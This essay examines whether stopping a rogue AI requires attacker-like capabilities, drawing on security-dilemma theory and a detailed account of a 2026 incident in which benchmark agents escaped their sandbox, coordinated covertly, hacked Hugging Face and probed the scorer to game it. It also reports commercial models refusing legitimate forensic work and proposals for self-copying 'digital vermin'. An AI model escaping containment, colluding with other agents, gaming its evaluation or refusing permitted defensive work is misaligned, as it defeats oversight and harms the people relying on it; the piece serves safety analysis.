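# Are the capabilities needed to stop a rogue AI the same ones an attacker would want?

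## What does it mean to neutralize a rogue AI, and what is being claimed?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control, in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. This definition follows Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a paper from the American policy research organization RAND on what a government could do once such a system had spread around the world. Neutralizing a rogue AI means stopping it from acting, whether by containing it, removing it or cutting off the computers it runs on. One possible means is a defender AI, an AI system that people use to find, contain or remove a rogue one. The difficulty is that the defender might have to break into computers, shut them down or persuade people, and an aggressor would also want those powers.

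Writers disagree about how bad things must get before control counts as lost. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This excludes an agent that its developer can switch off the same afternoon. Vermeer sets no such threshold and allows that incidents may vary widely in severity, though he studies only the catastrophic ones. The looser usage is better for asking what a defender needs, because defenders have to stop small incidents too.

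Gruetzemacher sorts hostile systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. The mildest is what he calls a nuisance rogue, which may resist being shut down but lacks the skill or access to be hard to contain. A swarm of self-copying agents can be a worse problem, even if each one is unsophisticated, because there are many of them in many places. A highly capable system that has only just escaped is dangerous but still depends on a few identifiable machines, so people have a short time to act. The worst case is a capable system that has already spread and prepared for attempts to remove it.

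He also treats accidents separately. Many AI systems may interact faster than people can supervise them, as trading programs do in a stock market flash crash, without any of them working against human control. Disconnecting the systems from each other often ends such an accident. Accidents involve no opponent to hunt, so the argument over shared capabilities is mostly about the hostile cases.

Rogue agents are now a practical problem. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own.) In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. By September 26, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent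 activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Defender AI is now practical too, at least in modest forms. In *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, Bomey and Sabin (2026) found executives and researchers looking to AI to help investigate and stop rogue agents, and reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had announced a platform for monitoring agents and potentially quarantining them. These products are still far from an AI system that can pursue another across the world's networks.

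### Flaws, exploits and dual use

Much of the argument relies on a few terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do something they shouldn't be able to do, such as read another customer's records by changing a number in a web address. An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for taking advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, but only on computers where someone installs it. Compute means the chips and data centers that AI systems run on, and without it a rogue AI is a set of files that can't do anything.

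An offensive capability is the ability to enter, control, damage or manipulate a target against its owner's will. Something is dual-use if people can use it for both protection and attack. A locksmith's picks, for example, can let either a tenant who has lost her keys or a burglar into a flat.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, call advanced AI systems "inherently dual-use", with some exceptions. Their example is pattern recognition. Software that learns what normal network traffic looks like can spot an intruder, and an intruder can use similar software to design an attack that looks normal. They say that whether a system leans toward attack or defense depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. They define offensive applications as those designed or used to conduct attacks, exploit vulnerabilities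 or disrupt systems, and defensive applications as those designed or used to protect, detect and respond to threats.

A defender AI that exploits a vulnerability to delete a rogue copy seems to fit both definitions. Corsi and colleagues add that offensive applications put society more at risk and defensive ones make it safer, but nobody can judge those results by inspecting the tool.

### The jobs

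Neutralizing a rogue AI can involve detecting it, finding every copy, reaching the machines it runs on, disabling it, keeping it from returning, and getting the cooperation of people whose help or permission is needed. A small incident may need only one or two of these. Gruetzemacher divides the same work into stages modeled on the usual response to a computer break-in: detection, verification, containment, threat neutralization and recovery. He uses "neutralization" more narrowly, to mean removing the rogue AI after containment has halted it.

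The record of 2026 suggests that detecting a rogue AI can be hard. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents involving its own agents until months later, though it rated both "critical". Defenders also have to work out what is causing the trouble. In the exercise that RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes, participants played a committee of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Proper attribution of the attack emerged as a key need because the international response depended on it.

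The problem of copies has no good parallel in the pursuit of a human criminal. An AI model is stored in files, which are easy to duplicate. The largest files hold its weights, the numbers that training produced. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI that splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news for signs that governments are relaxing their emergency measures. The program then gathers the pieces and restarts the AI. He concedes that an AI running across scattered devices might need excessive computation and respond very slowly, but it would still be running and would have learned from its first failure.

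Copies of a rogue AI may sit on computers that belong to its developer, a cloud company, a hospital, or someone in another country who has no idea they are there. A technician can log in if the owner agrees, but if the owner refuses or does not answer, the only option left is access without consent. Once someone has access, disabling the AI may mean deleting files, stopping a running program, or cutting off the network or the power, and these differ in how much they accomplish. Vermeer points out that shutting down the Internet would at best contain a rogue AI. Someone would still have to eradicate it, and would have to coordinate that work without the Internet.

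Keeping a rogue AI from returning requires patching systems, changing passwords and maintaining containment until the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher warns that governments that lift containment too early will have to start over, and he suggests that data centers restart first in a restricted "safe mode" while people check them. These steps require cooperation. Vermeer estimates that disconnecting the exchange points where the Internet's networks meet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement between countries. A rogue AI that is contained but still running might also try to persuade or deceive the people trying to remove it.

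### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that stopping a rogue AI takes the same capabilities as attacking may mean any of the following:

1. Defense and attack need the same knowledge.
2. Defense and attack need the same actions and tools.
3. A defender with these capabilities is as threatening as an attacker.

Each of these claims can be true without the one after it, but people often treat them as a single claim.

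A defender may need much of the same knowledge as an attacker but use it differently. An engineer who repairs a vulnerability has to understand how someone could abuse it, but she can write the patch without building an exploit or touching a computer that isn't hers. Similarly, a person who cuts the power to a data center has to know that the rogue AI depends on it. A saboteur could use that knowledge too, but the person cutting the power may be the building's own electrician.

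Now suppose that the locksmith also carries the same picks as the burglar and uses them in the same way. Her neighbors still feel safe because they know who she is, she comes when a householder calls, and the town can take away her license. They would stop feeling safe if burglars kept stealing her tools, or if she began opening doors at night on her own judgment that something bad was inside. Whether a defender AI deserves similar trust depends on whether people consent to what it does, who controls it, and whether its tools can be stolen, so a list of its skills is not enough to settle the question.

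Each piece of evidence therefore has to be matched to the claim it supports. Corsi and colleagues observe that the same underlying technology can serve both sides, which supports the claim about shared knowledge and, to some extent, the claim about shared tools. Vermeer supports the claim about tools more directly: one of the defenders he considers, a "hunter/killer AI" that would pursue a rogue from system to system, would need advanced offensive cyber capabilities. Gruetzemacher adds that such a system would likely need to be as unconstrained as the rogue itself to be effective. This comes closest to the claim about threat, because a lack of constraints is a large part of what makes a rogue AI frightening.

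Gruetzemacher ranks responses to a rogue AI by severity, and where he places a defensive AI depends on what kind it is. He lists "countermeasure AI" at the lowest level, with closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems. In a footnote, he places Vermeer's tools one level higher, with network shutdowns. The two placements are consistent if the milder countermeasure stays inside a single data center and the stronger one moves beyond it.

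### The security dilemma

The claim about threat is a version of the security dilemma, an old problem in the study of war in which the steps one party takes to protect itself make others less safe. The classic treatment is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis contrasted states, which have no higher authority to protect them, with a householder, who can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except criminals. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that strong threatened any country with a coast to raid, trade to cut off or colonies to isolate, largely regardless of what the British intended.

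Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defense has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. He splits this into two questions, how many dollars of defense it takes to offset a dollar spent on attack, and whether it is better to strike first or to wait. Leaders' beliefs about which has the advantage also matter. Before the First World War, most European leaders thought attack had the advantage and armed and mobilized accordingly, but trench warfare turned out to favor defense.

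The other variable is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also enable it to attack. Jervis wrote that an advantage for defense only eases the dilemma, while a clear difference between attack and defense "comes close to abolishing it". Together the two variables give four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defense look alike | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but all sides may still find enough security |
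| Attack and defense look different | No dilemma; aggression is possible, but others get warning | Doubly stable |

Whether others can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones matters because a government that builds an AI to hunt rogue AIs in other people's networks may look, from outside, exactly like one preparing to attack those networks. Its rivals would have to guess at its intentions and would get no warning if those intentions changed. If some defensive systems are clearly useless for attack, a government could build those without alarming anyone.

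Between the world wars, diplomats tried at length to draw this line for ordinary weapons, but could not agree. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga held that a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on which end of it one was looking at. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that some cases clearly fell on one side or the other, even without a fine line between them. Jervis sided with Simon, with reservations, and proposed the test that a purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out of one's own territory but cannot enter the enemy's. Fortresses pass this test. If "territory" means the computers that a party owns or has permission to use, an alarm on one's own network also passes, but a hunter/killer AI that enters other people's machines does not.

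Passing the test does not guarantee that others will feel safe. In 1936, by Churchill's account, the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer invade Germany to help them, and would reconsider their foreign policies. Germany's eastern neighbors had reason to fear the fortifications even though they could not move.

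## Why would a defender need the powers it is meant to defeat?

The simplest reason to think that a defender needs an attacker's powers is that strengthening its own machines will not stop a rogue AI already running on other people's computers. Somebody has to reach the AI there. In Jervis's account, a fortress likewise protects only the ground it stands on. A more ambitious argument holds that the defender needs an attacker's powers even to protect its own machines.

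### The symmetry thesis

An AI is "aligned" if it reliably acts as the people responsible for it intend, and "misaligned" if it does not. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes that an aligned AI can protect humanity indefinitely from misaligned AI that threatens human existence only if the defender has "broadly speaking all the capabilities" of the systems it defends against. The defense also must not ruin humanity's prospects, which rules out crude solutions such as destroying every computer on Earth.

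The argument starts from the possibility that somebody may build dangerous AI even if others choose not to. To do catastrophic harm, a misaligned AI would have to exploit some weakness, such as a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, so someone has to guard those weaknesses for as long as such an AI might appear. If people can't do that unaided, they need an AI of their own that understands the weaknesses as well as the misaligned AI does.

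The post also puts the claim more starkly, saying that a defender with the same resources as the attacker should be able to do all the damage the attacker could. This goes well beyond shared knowledge to include the means of doing harm.

Under this thesis, the defender needs the same kinds of capability as the attacker, though perhaps at a higher or lower level, and it may need others too. For example, security services have to be able to win a gunfight with terrorists, but they also have to track suspects, which terrorists don't have to do.

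One reason given in the post is that attack and defense require the same understanding of the world. They involve different planning problems, since an attacker has to find one vulnerability while a defender has to deal with all of them, but both require an understanding of programming, operating systems and networks. Reformed criminal hackers can do useful security work, and security professionals could write malware if they wanted to. A commenter on the LessWrong page objected that few people on either side understand computers comprehensively. The author replied that the argument requires only that both sides have the same kind of knowledge, even if it is partial.

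Both sides also have to search for vulnerabilities. In everyday computer security, a defender can let attackers find some of them and fix each one after the first break-in. This doesn't work if the first break-in could be catastrophic, so the defender has to search in advance.

The third reason is that a lopsided conflict can include evenly matched fights. An occupying army and a guerrilla force differ in size, aims and equipment, but when guerrillas ambush a patrol, both sides need marksmanship, tactics and coordination. The AI equivalent might be a defending AI and a rogue AI running on the same computer, each trying to shut the other out.

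A defender needs an attacker's knowledge because both have to understand and search for the same things. It needs the attacker's tools only if it has to fight at close quarters, which it can sometimes avoid. For example, police who surround a house don't have to outshoot the man inside if they can wait for him to come out.

The post also gives a reason to doubt its own thesis. Although a defender has to rule out every vulnerability and an attacker needs to find only one, the defender may not have to check every possibility, which would be infeasible. One measure can remove a whole class of attacks, including those that nobody has thought of. For example, disconnecting a computer from every network protects it from all attacks that arrive over a network, even if the defender doesn't know how they work. The post's example is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to rule out certain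 kinds of flaw in software and takes very different skills from hacking.

This exception considerably weakens the argument from searching, but the exception applies much less to a rogue AI already running on a stranger's computer, because the defender can't rebuild or disconnect a machine it doesn't control.

In the comments, a reader compared the symmetry thesis with the strategy-stealing assumption from AI alignment research, which holds that people with capable aligned AI could copy any strategy a misaligned AI used to gain power. Since people start with most of the world's resources, copying would let them keep their lead. The author replied that this assumes the defender can do what the attacker does, whereas the symmetry thesis is that the defender has no easier way. Causing a pandemic that kills everyone and preventing one are clearly different problems, so the claim that prevention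 requires largely the same skills needs an argument. If both ideas were right, a defender would have to be as capable as its opponent but no more so. The author suspected that neither was entirely right, and had introduced the thesis as "not well argued for" and possibly too strong, so it is best read as a conjecture with some plausible mechanisms behind it.

### Could a weak AI do the job?

If the thesis holds, a weak AI cannot defend against a strong one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, had already reached this conclusion by a different argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). It lists many reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.

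Yudkowsky expects that once one group can build an AGI capable of destroying the world, several others will be able to do so within about two years, because the chips are widely available and the methods keep improving. A careful group that builds only a harmless system would not stop the careless ones. To stop them, it would need to perform what he calls a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that most AI models run on. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take.

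He then argues that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act. If the act needed little ability, people could already do it without AI. If it needs more ability than people have, the AI must be powerful, and he doubts that anyone could confine its power to the approved task, just as an AI that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Even a safe defender would therefore be capable of killing everyone, and its builders would rely on its design to prevent that, as the operators of a nuclear reactor rely on the reactor's design to prevent a meltdown.

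The weak step is inferring that people can't do something because they haven't done it. Governments might have all the skills they need to restrict AI and still fail because they can't agree. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a scenario in which the world coordinates to develop the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities, which may lead to a global halt. This would take enormous political effort, but it wouldn't require an AI that could overpower anyone. Yudkowsky responds that an agreement among the leading companies or countries only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.

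Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts much of the pessimism, and thinks people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful misaligned systems were already running on a server farm. But he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because aligned AI can reduce the danger beforehand in several smaller ways. It can advance alignment research, produce convincing demonstrations of the risk, and use up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. For example, other systems could already have fixed the easy vulnerabilities and put idle computers to work, leaving a rogue AI fewer openings.

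Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about timing. Yudkowsky often imagines one system suddenly becoming able to overwhelm everybody. Christiano expects abilities to improve more gradually, so slightly weaker systems will have changed the world before the most dangerous ones arrive. If Christiano is right, a moderately capable defender could do useful work early on, even if it would lose to a much stronger rogue later.

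Christiano also objects to the power that a pivotal act would require. A company strong enough to restrict everyone else's computers could also dictate a new world order, and states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. This is a severe security dilemma, because those states would have reason to act before the company finished its defender. He prefers ordinary political influence, although he concedes that international coordination has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was smaller.

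Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that planning to shut down all other AGI projects by force harms the institutions that adopt the plan. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes that many people and institutions make the necessary change through many separate acts. He writes that this takes more coordination but may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks.

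The replies have critics too. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a future in which people can control their AGIs but nobody performs a pivotal act. The number of AGIs that can improve themselves then keeps growing, and the defenses have to hold against all of them. A commenter there pointed out that people use "pivotal act" to mean either gaining control of the world forever or preventing any other AGI from gaining it for the foreseeable future. The second might be much easier, and it is closer to a defender AI's purpose.

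The same dispute came up in 2025, after the scenario *AI 2027* predicted superhuman AI within a few years and, by 2030, either utopia or annihilation. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the LessWrong discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a critic challenged him to write his own version, in which misaligned AIs fail to take over even though corporate and political leaders have come to trust them. The critic predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain how people built the tools meant to resist the AIs' persuasion. This is a fair test of any plan relying on many modest defenses, because someone has to put those defenses in place before they are needed, possibly with help from the systems they are meant to guard against.

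Whether several modest defenses are enough depends on how an attack could succeed. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, favor several imperfect layers, so that one layer catches what another misses. They add a condition, which they call the single domain theorem, that strong defenses elsewhere won't help if a rogue AI can win in one area and winning there is enough to take over. In their hypothetical case, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. A defense has to interrupt that sequence somewhere, but keeping the weapon off the network could do that and takes no offensive skill.

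Christiano's reply therefore seriously weakens the idea that safety depends on one overwhelmingly powerful defender. But it helps less once prevention has failed and copies of a rogue AI are running on computers that no defender has permission to access. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is pessimistic that even well-behaved AGIs could protect the world at that stage, partly because responsible people may be reluctant to let them act aggressively.

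### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer considers what the United States could do if it had to fight a rogue AI alone and at short notice. He examines nuclear electromagnetic pulses, an Internet shutdown and two kinds of AI tool.

Vermeer calls one defense "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, who had imagined digital organisms escaping from simulations into real computers. Vermeer treats the world's computers as an ecosystem and the rogue AI as a new species taking it over. People would respond by releasing a competing pest. The vermin would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and occupy the processors with useless calculations, leaving the rogue AI less compute. He likens this to a fork bomb, a program that repeatedly launches copies of itself, and to cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine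 cryptocurrency.

Digital vermin would only have to get into computers everywhere and use up their computing capacity, without identifying the rogue AI or deleting it. This would harm the computers' owners, since a hospital server that is too busy to run a rogue AI is probably too busy to retrieve patient records.

Vermeer lists three requirements for the vermin. They need advanced offensive cyber capabilities to establish themselves and run on new systems. They have to modify themselves well enough to colonize unfamiliar environments and compete with the rogue. Ideally, they also have a built-in kill switch so people can remove them afterwards. He treats the switch as optional because stopping the rogue might matter more than cleaning up, and because the rogue might discover the switch and use it against the vermin. But a program that copies and modifies itself across other people's computers,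 and that nobody can turn off, would be very hard to distinguish from the rogue AI it was meant to stop.

His other proposal, the hunter/killer AI, needs the same offensive cyber capabilities. It must also be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an adaptable opponent with significant compute of its own, while remaining under human control or effectively aligned with people.

For both tools, Vermeer assumes that the offensive capabilities would be practical to obtain, because a rogue AI that had spread so far would presumably have them already. That shows such capabilities can exist, but a defender would still have to get them. The rogue's developer might have another copy of the model with the same skills, but would then have to explain why that copy wouldn't go rogue too. Offensive skill might also not be enough, since Vermeer notes that the vermin could enter machines under the rogue's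 control only if the rogue had not already secured them.

His greatest doubt about the hunter/killer AI is that it may be impossible to make it both effective and controllable. A rogue AI can act without asking anyone, and a hunter that has to wait for approval or refuse certain actions might lose to it. People could pair the hunter with a second AI that keeps it within limits, but the limits might make it too weak to win. He suggests that giving the hunter access to entire data centers might compensate for the restrictions.

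Vermeer introduces both proposals as "tool AI", meaning narrow systems whose ability to act independently has been removed or restricted. But after listing what the hunter/killer must do, he suspects that it may need the same independence as the rogue. He still considers AI tools relatively more likely to work than electromagnetic pulses or an Internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. The worry that winning may conflict with staying under control is reasonable, but nobody has tested it in a contest of this kind.

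The scenario also makes break-ins look more necessary than they might be. Vermeer deliberately looked for options with global reach that one country could carry out alone, and left out local measures such as dividing up networks or cutting power to a data center. A defender with no time to ask the owners of foreign computers has to enter every one without consent. He concludes that planning with partners before a crisis could allow coordinated local, regional and national responses instead. The offensive power a defender needs therefore depends partly on how many owners have agreed in advance to let it in.

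### An illustration with a thousand machines

Suppose that a rogue AI is running on 1,000 machines, with one copy on each. The defender owns 900 of them or has their owners' permission, so it stops those copies at the same moment using only an administrator's password. It needs offensive power to stop the copies on the other 100 machines, whose owners have refused permission or can't be reached.

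If 100 of 1,000 copies survive and their number doubles every day, there are 200 after one day, 400 after two and 800 after three. They are back to 1,000 after about 3.3 days, because a tenfold increase takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings. In general, the recovery time is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(original copies ÷ surviving copies).

| Time for the copies to double | Recovery from 100 copies | Recovery from 10 copies | Recovery from 1 copy |
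|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.3 hours | 6.6 hours | 10 hours |
| 1 day | 3.3 days | 6.6 days | 10 days |
| 30 days | 100 days | 199 days | 299 days |

The 900 machines required no offensive capability. A defender would need it only for the 100 that nobody has permission to touch. Otto and SammyDMartin observe that a private company using defensive AI may have few legal options outside its clients' servers. They also discuss permission from the rogue AI's owner, which would give a defender legal grounds to stop it. But the AI's owner is not the computer's owner, so a developer can agree to the deletion of its runaway model without having any right to access the hospital server that holds a copy.

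Suppose the defender does break into 80 of the 100 machines. The 20 surviving copies grow back to 1,000 in about 5.6 days, a little over two days later than if the defender had done nothing. Offensive power ends the problem only if the defender can use it to reach every copy or to keep removing copies faster than they multiply.

This result depends partly on the assumption that the AI copies itself quickly. If the number of copies doubles daily, the defender has to remove half of them every day just to keep the number steady. If doubling takes 30 days, removing about 2.3 percent a day is enough, which at first means two or three machines. A few people might manage that by tracking down the owners and asking them by phone to remove the copies. Copying speed also depends on the size of the model and the connection it uses. Sending a terabyte of model files at 100 megabits a second takes about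 22 hours, so daily doubling would be close to the limit for a model of that size over such connections, but slow for one moving between data centers.

The other assumption is that the rogue AI always has more machines to spread to. If the defender cleans the 900 machines but leaves the original vulnerability in place, the rogue can return to them. If the defender patches them, the rogue needs 900 other machines, and Vermeer expects that it might have to scrounge for computing resources among scattered devices while fighting their defenses. If only 50 suitable machines remained, the rogue would stop growing at 150 copies, however quickly it could copy itself.

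In an intermediate case, each copy still produces one new copy a day, but nine out of ten new copies land on machines whose owners let the defender remove them at once. The total then grows by 10 percent a day, and recovery takes about 24 days instead of 3.3. The defender gains almost three weeks without breaking into anything, and can use that time to find the owners of the remaining 100 machines. The modest measures that Christiano favors would help most here, since each computer already patched or monitored is one fewer for the rogue to use.

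## What did it take to stop the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026?

The attack on Hugging Face lets us check the argument against a real defense. The defenders had to understand how the agents had broken in, but with one possible exception, every step they took was something people can ordinarily do on computers they run.

### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to write a working exploit for a particular vulnerability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to see the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, sealed environments meant to have no direct access to the Internet, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. Starting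 on July 8, they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in that service to get online.

The agents then took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. They also collected Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the Internet. On July 11 they uploaded datasets designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. Less than 13 hours after the first command ran, the agents had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines.

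Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline of the intrusion. The company recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13, according to its summary, which is reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account of the same document by the technology firm noze, reports that 7,677 of the actions took place on July 11. More than a quarter took place on the first two days, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's servers.

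METR examined the attack from the agents' side, using their messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

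Hugging Face believed the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, a check OpenAI had never implemented. METR also found that the agents recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

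### What each defensive measure required

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the attack ended, lists most of what the company did. The table shows separately how much control over machines and how much understanding of attacks each measure required.

| Measure | Control over machines | Understanding of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the break-in | Access to the company's own security records | Some, to recognize suspicious events |
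| Cutting off network access | An owner's ordinary powers | Little |
| Closing the entry path | An owner's ordinary powers | Considerable, to see how the datasets ran commands |
| Rebuilding machines | An owner's ordinary powers | Little |
| Revoking credentials | The powers of whoever issued them | Little to revoke them, more to learn which ones the agents took |
| Analyzing the logs | Possession of the logs | A great deal |

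Hugging Face detected the break-in partly by using a language model to sort through security alerts, a combination of which revealed the attack. Noze reports that several security tools picked up signs of the attack while it was happening, but that the company had not rated the alerts as serious enough or connected them. The agents first extracted secrets from a server early on Saturday, July 11, but Hugging Face did not cut off their access until Monday. Being better at hacking would not have fixed this delay. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

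To close the entry path, the engineers had to understand how a dataset could make a server run commands, but they had to change only their own software.

Hugging Face rebuilt the machines it knew the agents had compromised. Rebuilding a machine takes less understanding than cleaning it, because rebuilding removes what the intruder left behind without anyone having to find it.

Defenders can revoke credentials, which attackers usually can't do. The company that issued a stolen password can disable it everywhere at once. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew were affected and began replacing others as a precaution, so it depended less on knowing exactly what the agents had taken. This mattered because, according to noze, the agents had also stolen a key that let them create valid new credentials.

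Analyzing the logs required the most knowledge of how attacks work. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, so that it could reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It estimated that this took hours instead of days. The intruders had encrypted much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after reproducing the encryption key.

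Decoding an attacker's messages and working out what its exploits do are skills an attacker would also want. But here the defenders used them to read a record of what had already happened. The analysis therefore supports the claim that defense and attack need the same knowledge, but offers little evidence that they need the same actions.

### Why the commercial models refused

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial models that run on their developers' servers. These models have guardrails, the training and filters that make them refuse certain requests. The logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the guardrails blocked the work. Hugging Face said this happened because the guardrails could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker.

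Anthropic's models refused much of the analysis, but apparently not all of it. Hugging Face named no models in its first disclosure, but wrote in its later timeline that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Press accounts differ about which models refused. TechNode (2026) described a single leading American model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) referred to several, and mentioned the protections on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an example of such guardrails, which could give the impression that Sol was one of the models that refused.

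OpenAI's safeguards, like Anthropic's, got in the way. METR had trouble using GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the agents' records until OpenAI gave it access without the filters for hacking-related requests. METR described this access as crucial to its work.

In Jervis's terms, the guardrails did not distinguish attack from defense. Someone who wants to understand an exploit may paste in the same code as someone who wants to use it. Asking users about their intentions doesn't solve the problem, because attackers in recent breaches tricked models by presenting their requests as legitimate defensive work, according to AsiaOne.

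Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Hugging Face ran it on its own servers, where no outside company's filters could block the analysis. This also kept the logs, and the credentials they referred to, inside the company.

After the break-in, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack, and added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Its co-founder Clement Delangue went further, writing that all defenders needed more powerful models "without restrictions". Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by AsiaOne, wanted developers to control who gets which capabilities instead of removing the guardrails. OpenAI soon admitted Hugging Face to its access program for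 trusted users.

The refusals show that filters can obstruct a defender who is doing nothing offensive, but not that the filters prolonged the attack. Forlini writes that Hugging Face first tried to "fight the attack" with Anthropic's models, but Hugging Face described the blocked work as forensic analysis, and nothing in its disclosure suggests that the agents stayed longer because of the refusals.

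METR thinks OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions if OpenAI had left them on, although it did not test this. In July, guardrails restricted only the defenders, because OpenAI was running the attacking models without them in its own test.

An unrestricted model creates a different problem when it belongs to the same family as the one under investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack, and METR used the same model to work out what they had done. The model often uncritically accepted the attacking agents' point of view. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not notice the model lying deliberately but could not rule it out. This is a mild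 form of the problem with using another copy of a rogue AI to defend against it.

### The counter-intervention

Hugging Face got an important part of its evidence from a computer it did not own. The agents had run their campaign from the Modal customer's sandbox, and their logs were still there. In the passage Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face wrote that it retrieved some of these logs "during our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion" and used them to reconstruct what the agents had done.

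Hugging Face did not define "counter-intervention" in that passage. The word could suggest that the company hacked back, but it may just mean the whole effort to drive the agents out, which also led to the recovery of the logs.

It is also unclear whether the sandbox's owner consented to Hugging Face retrieving the logs. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the customer had published an access point through which anyone on the Internet could run code in its sandboxes, and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI identifies the program as part of CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark project, and describes at length what the agents did there. Bubna's statement explains how the agents got in, but neither account explains how Hugging Face got the logs. The customer may have handed them over, Modal may have helped, or Hugging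 Face may have acted without asking either of them.

If the sandbox's owner cooperated, this was an ordinary exchange between two victims of the same attack. If Hugging Face entered without permission, that was the only known step in its defense that used the kind of power an attacker would want. Either way, the defenders wanted some of the best evidence about the attack, which was on a stranger's machine.

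### Switching the agents off

Hugging Face's measures ended the agents' access to its systems but did not stop the agents from running. The agents had been sending commands to Hugging Face's servers, while their models ran on computers under OpenAI's control. If a rogue AI instead put a copy of itself on every machine it entered, an owner who rebuilt a machine would also destroy a copy.

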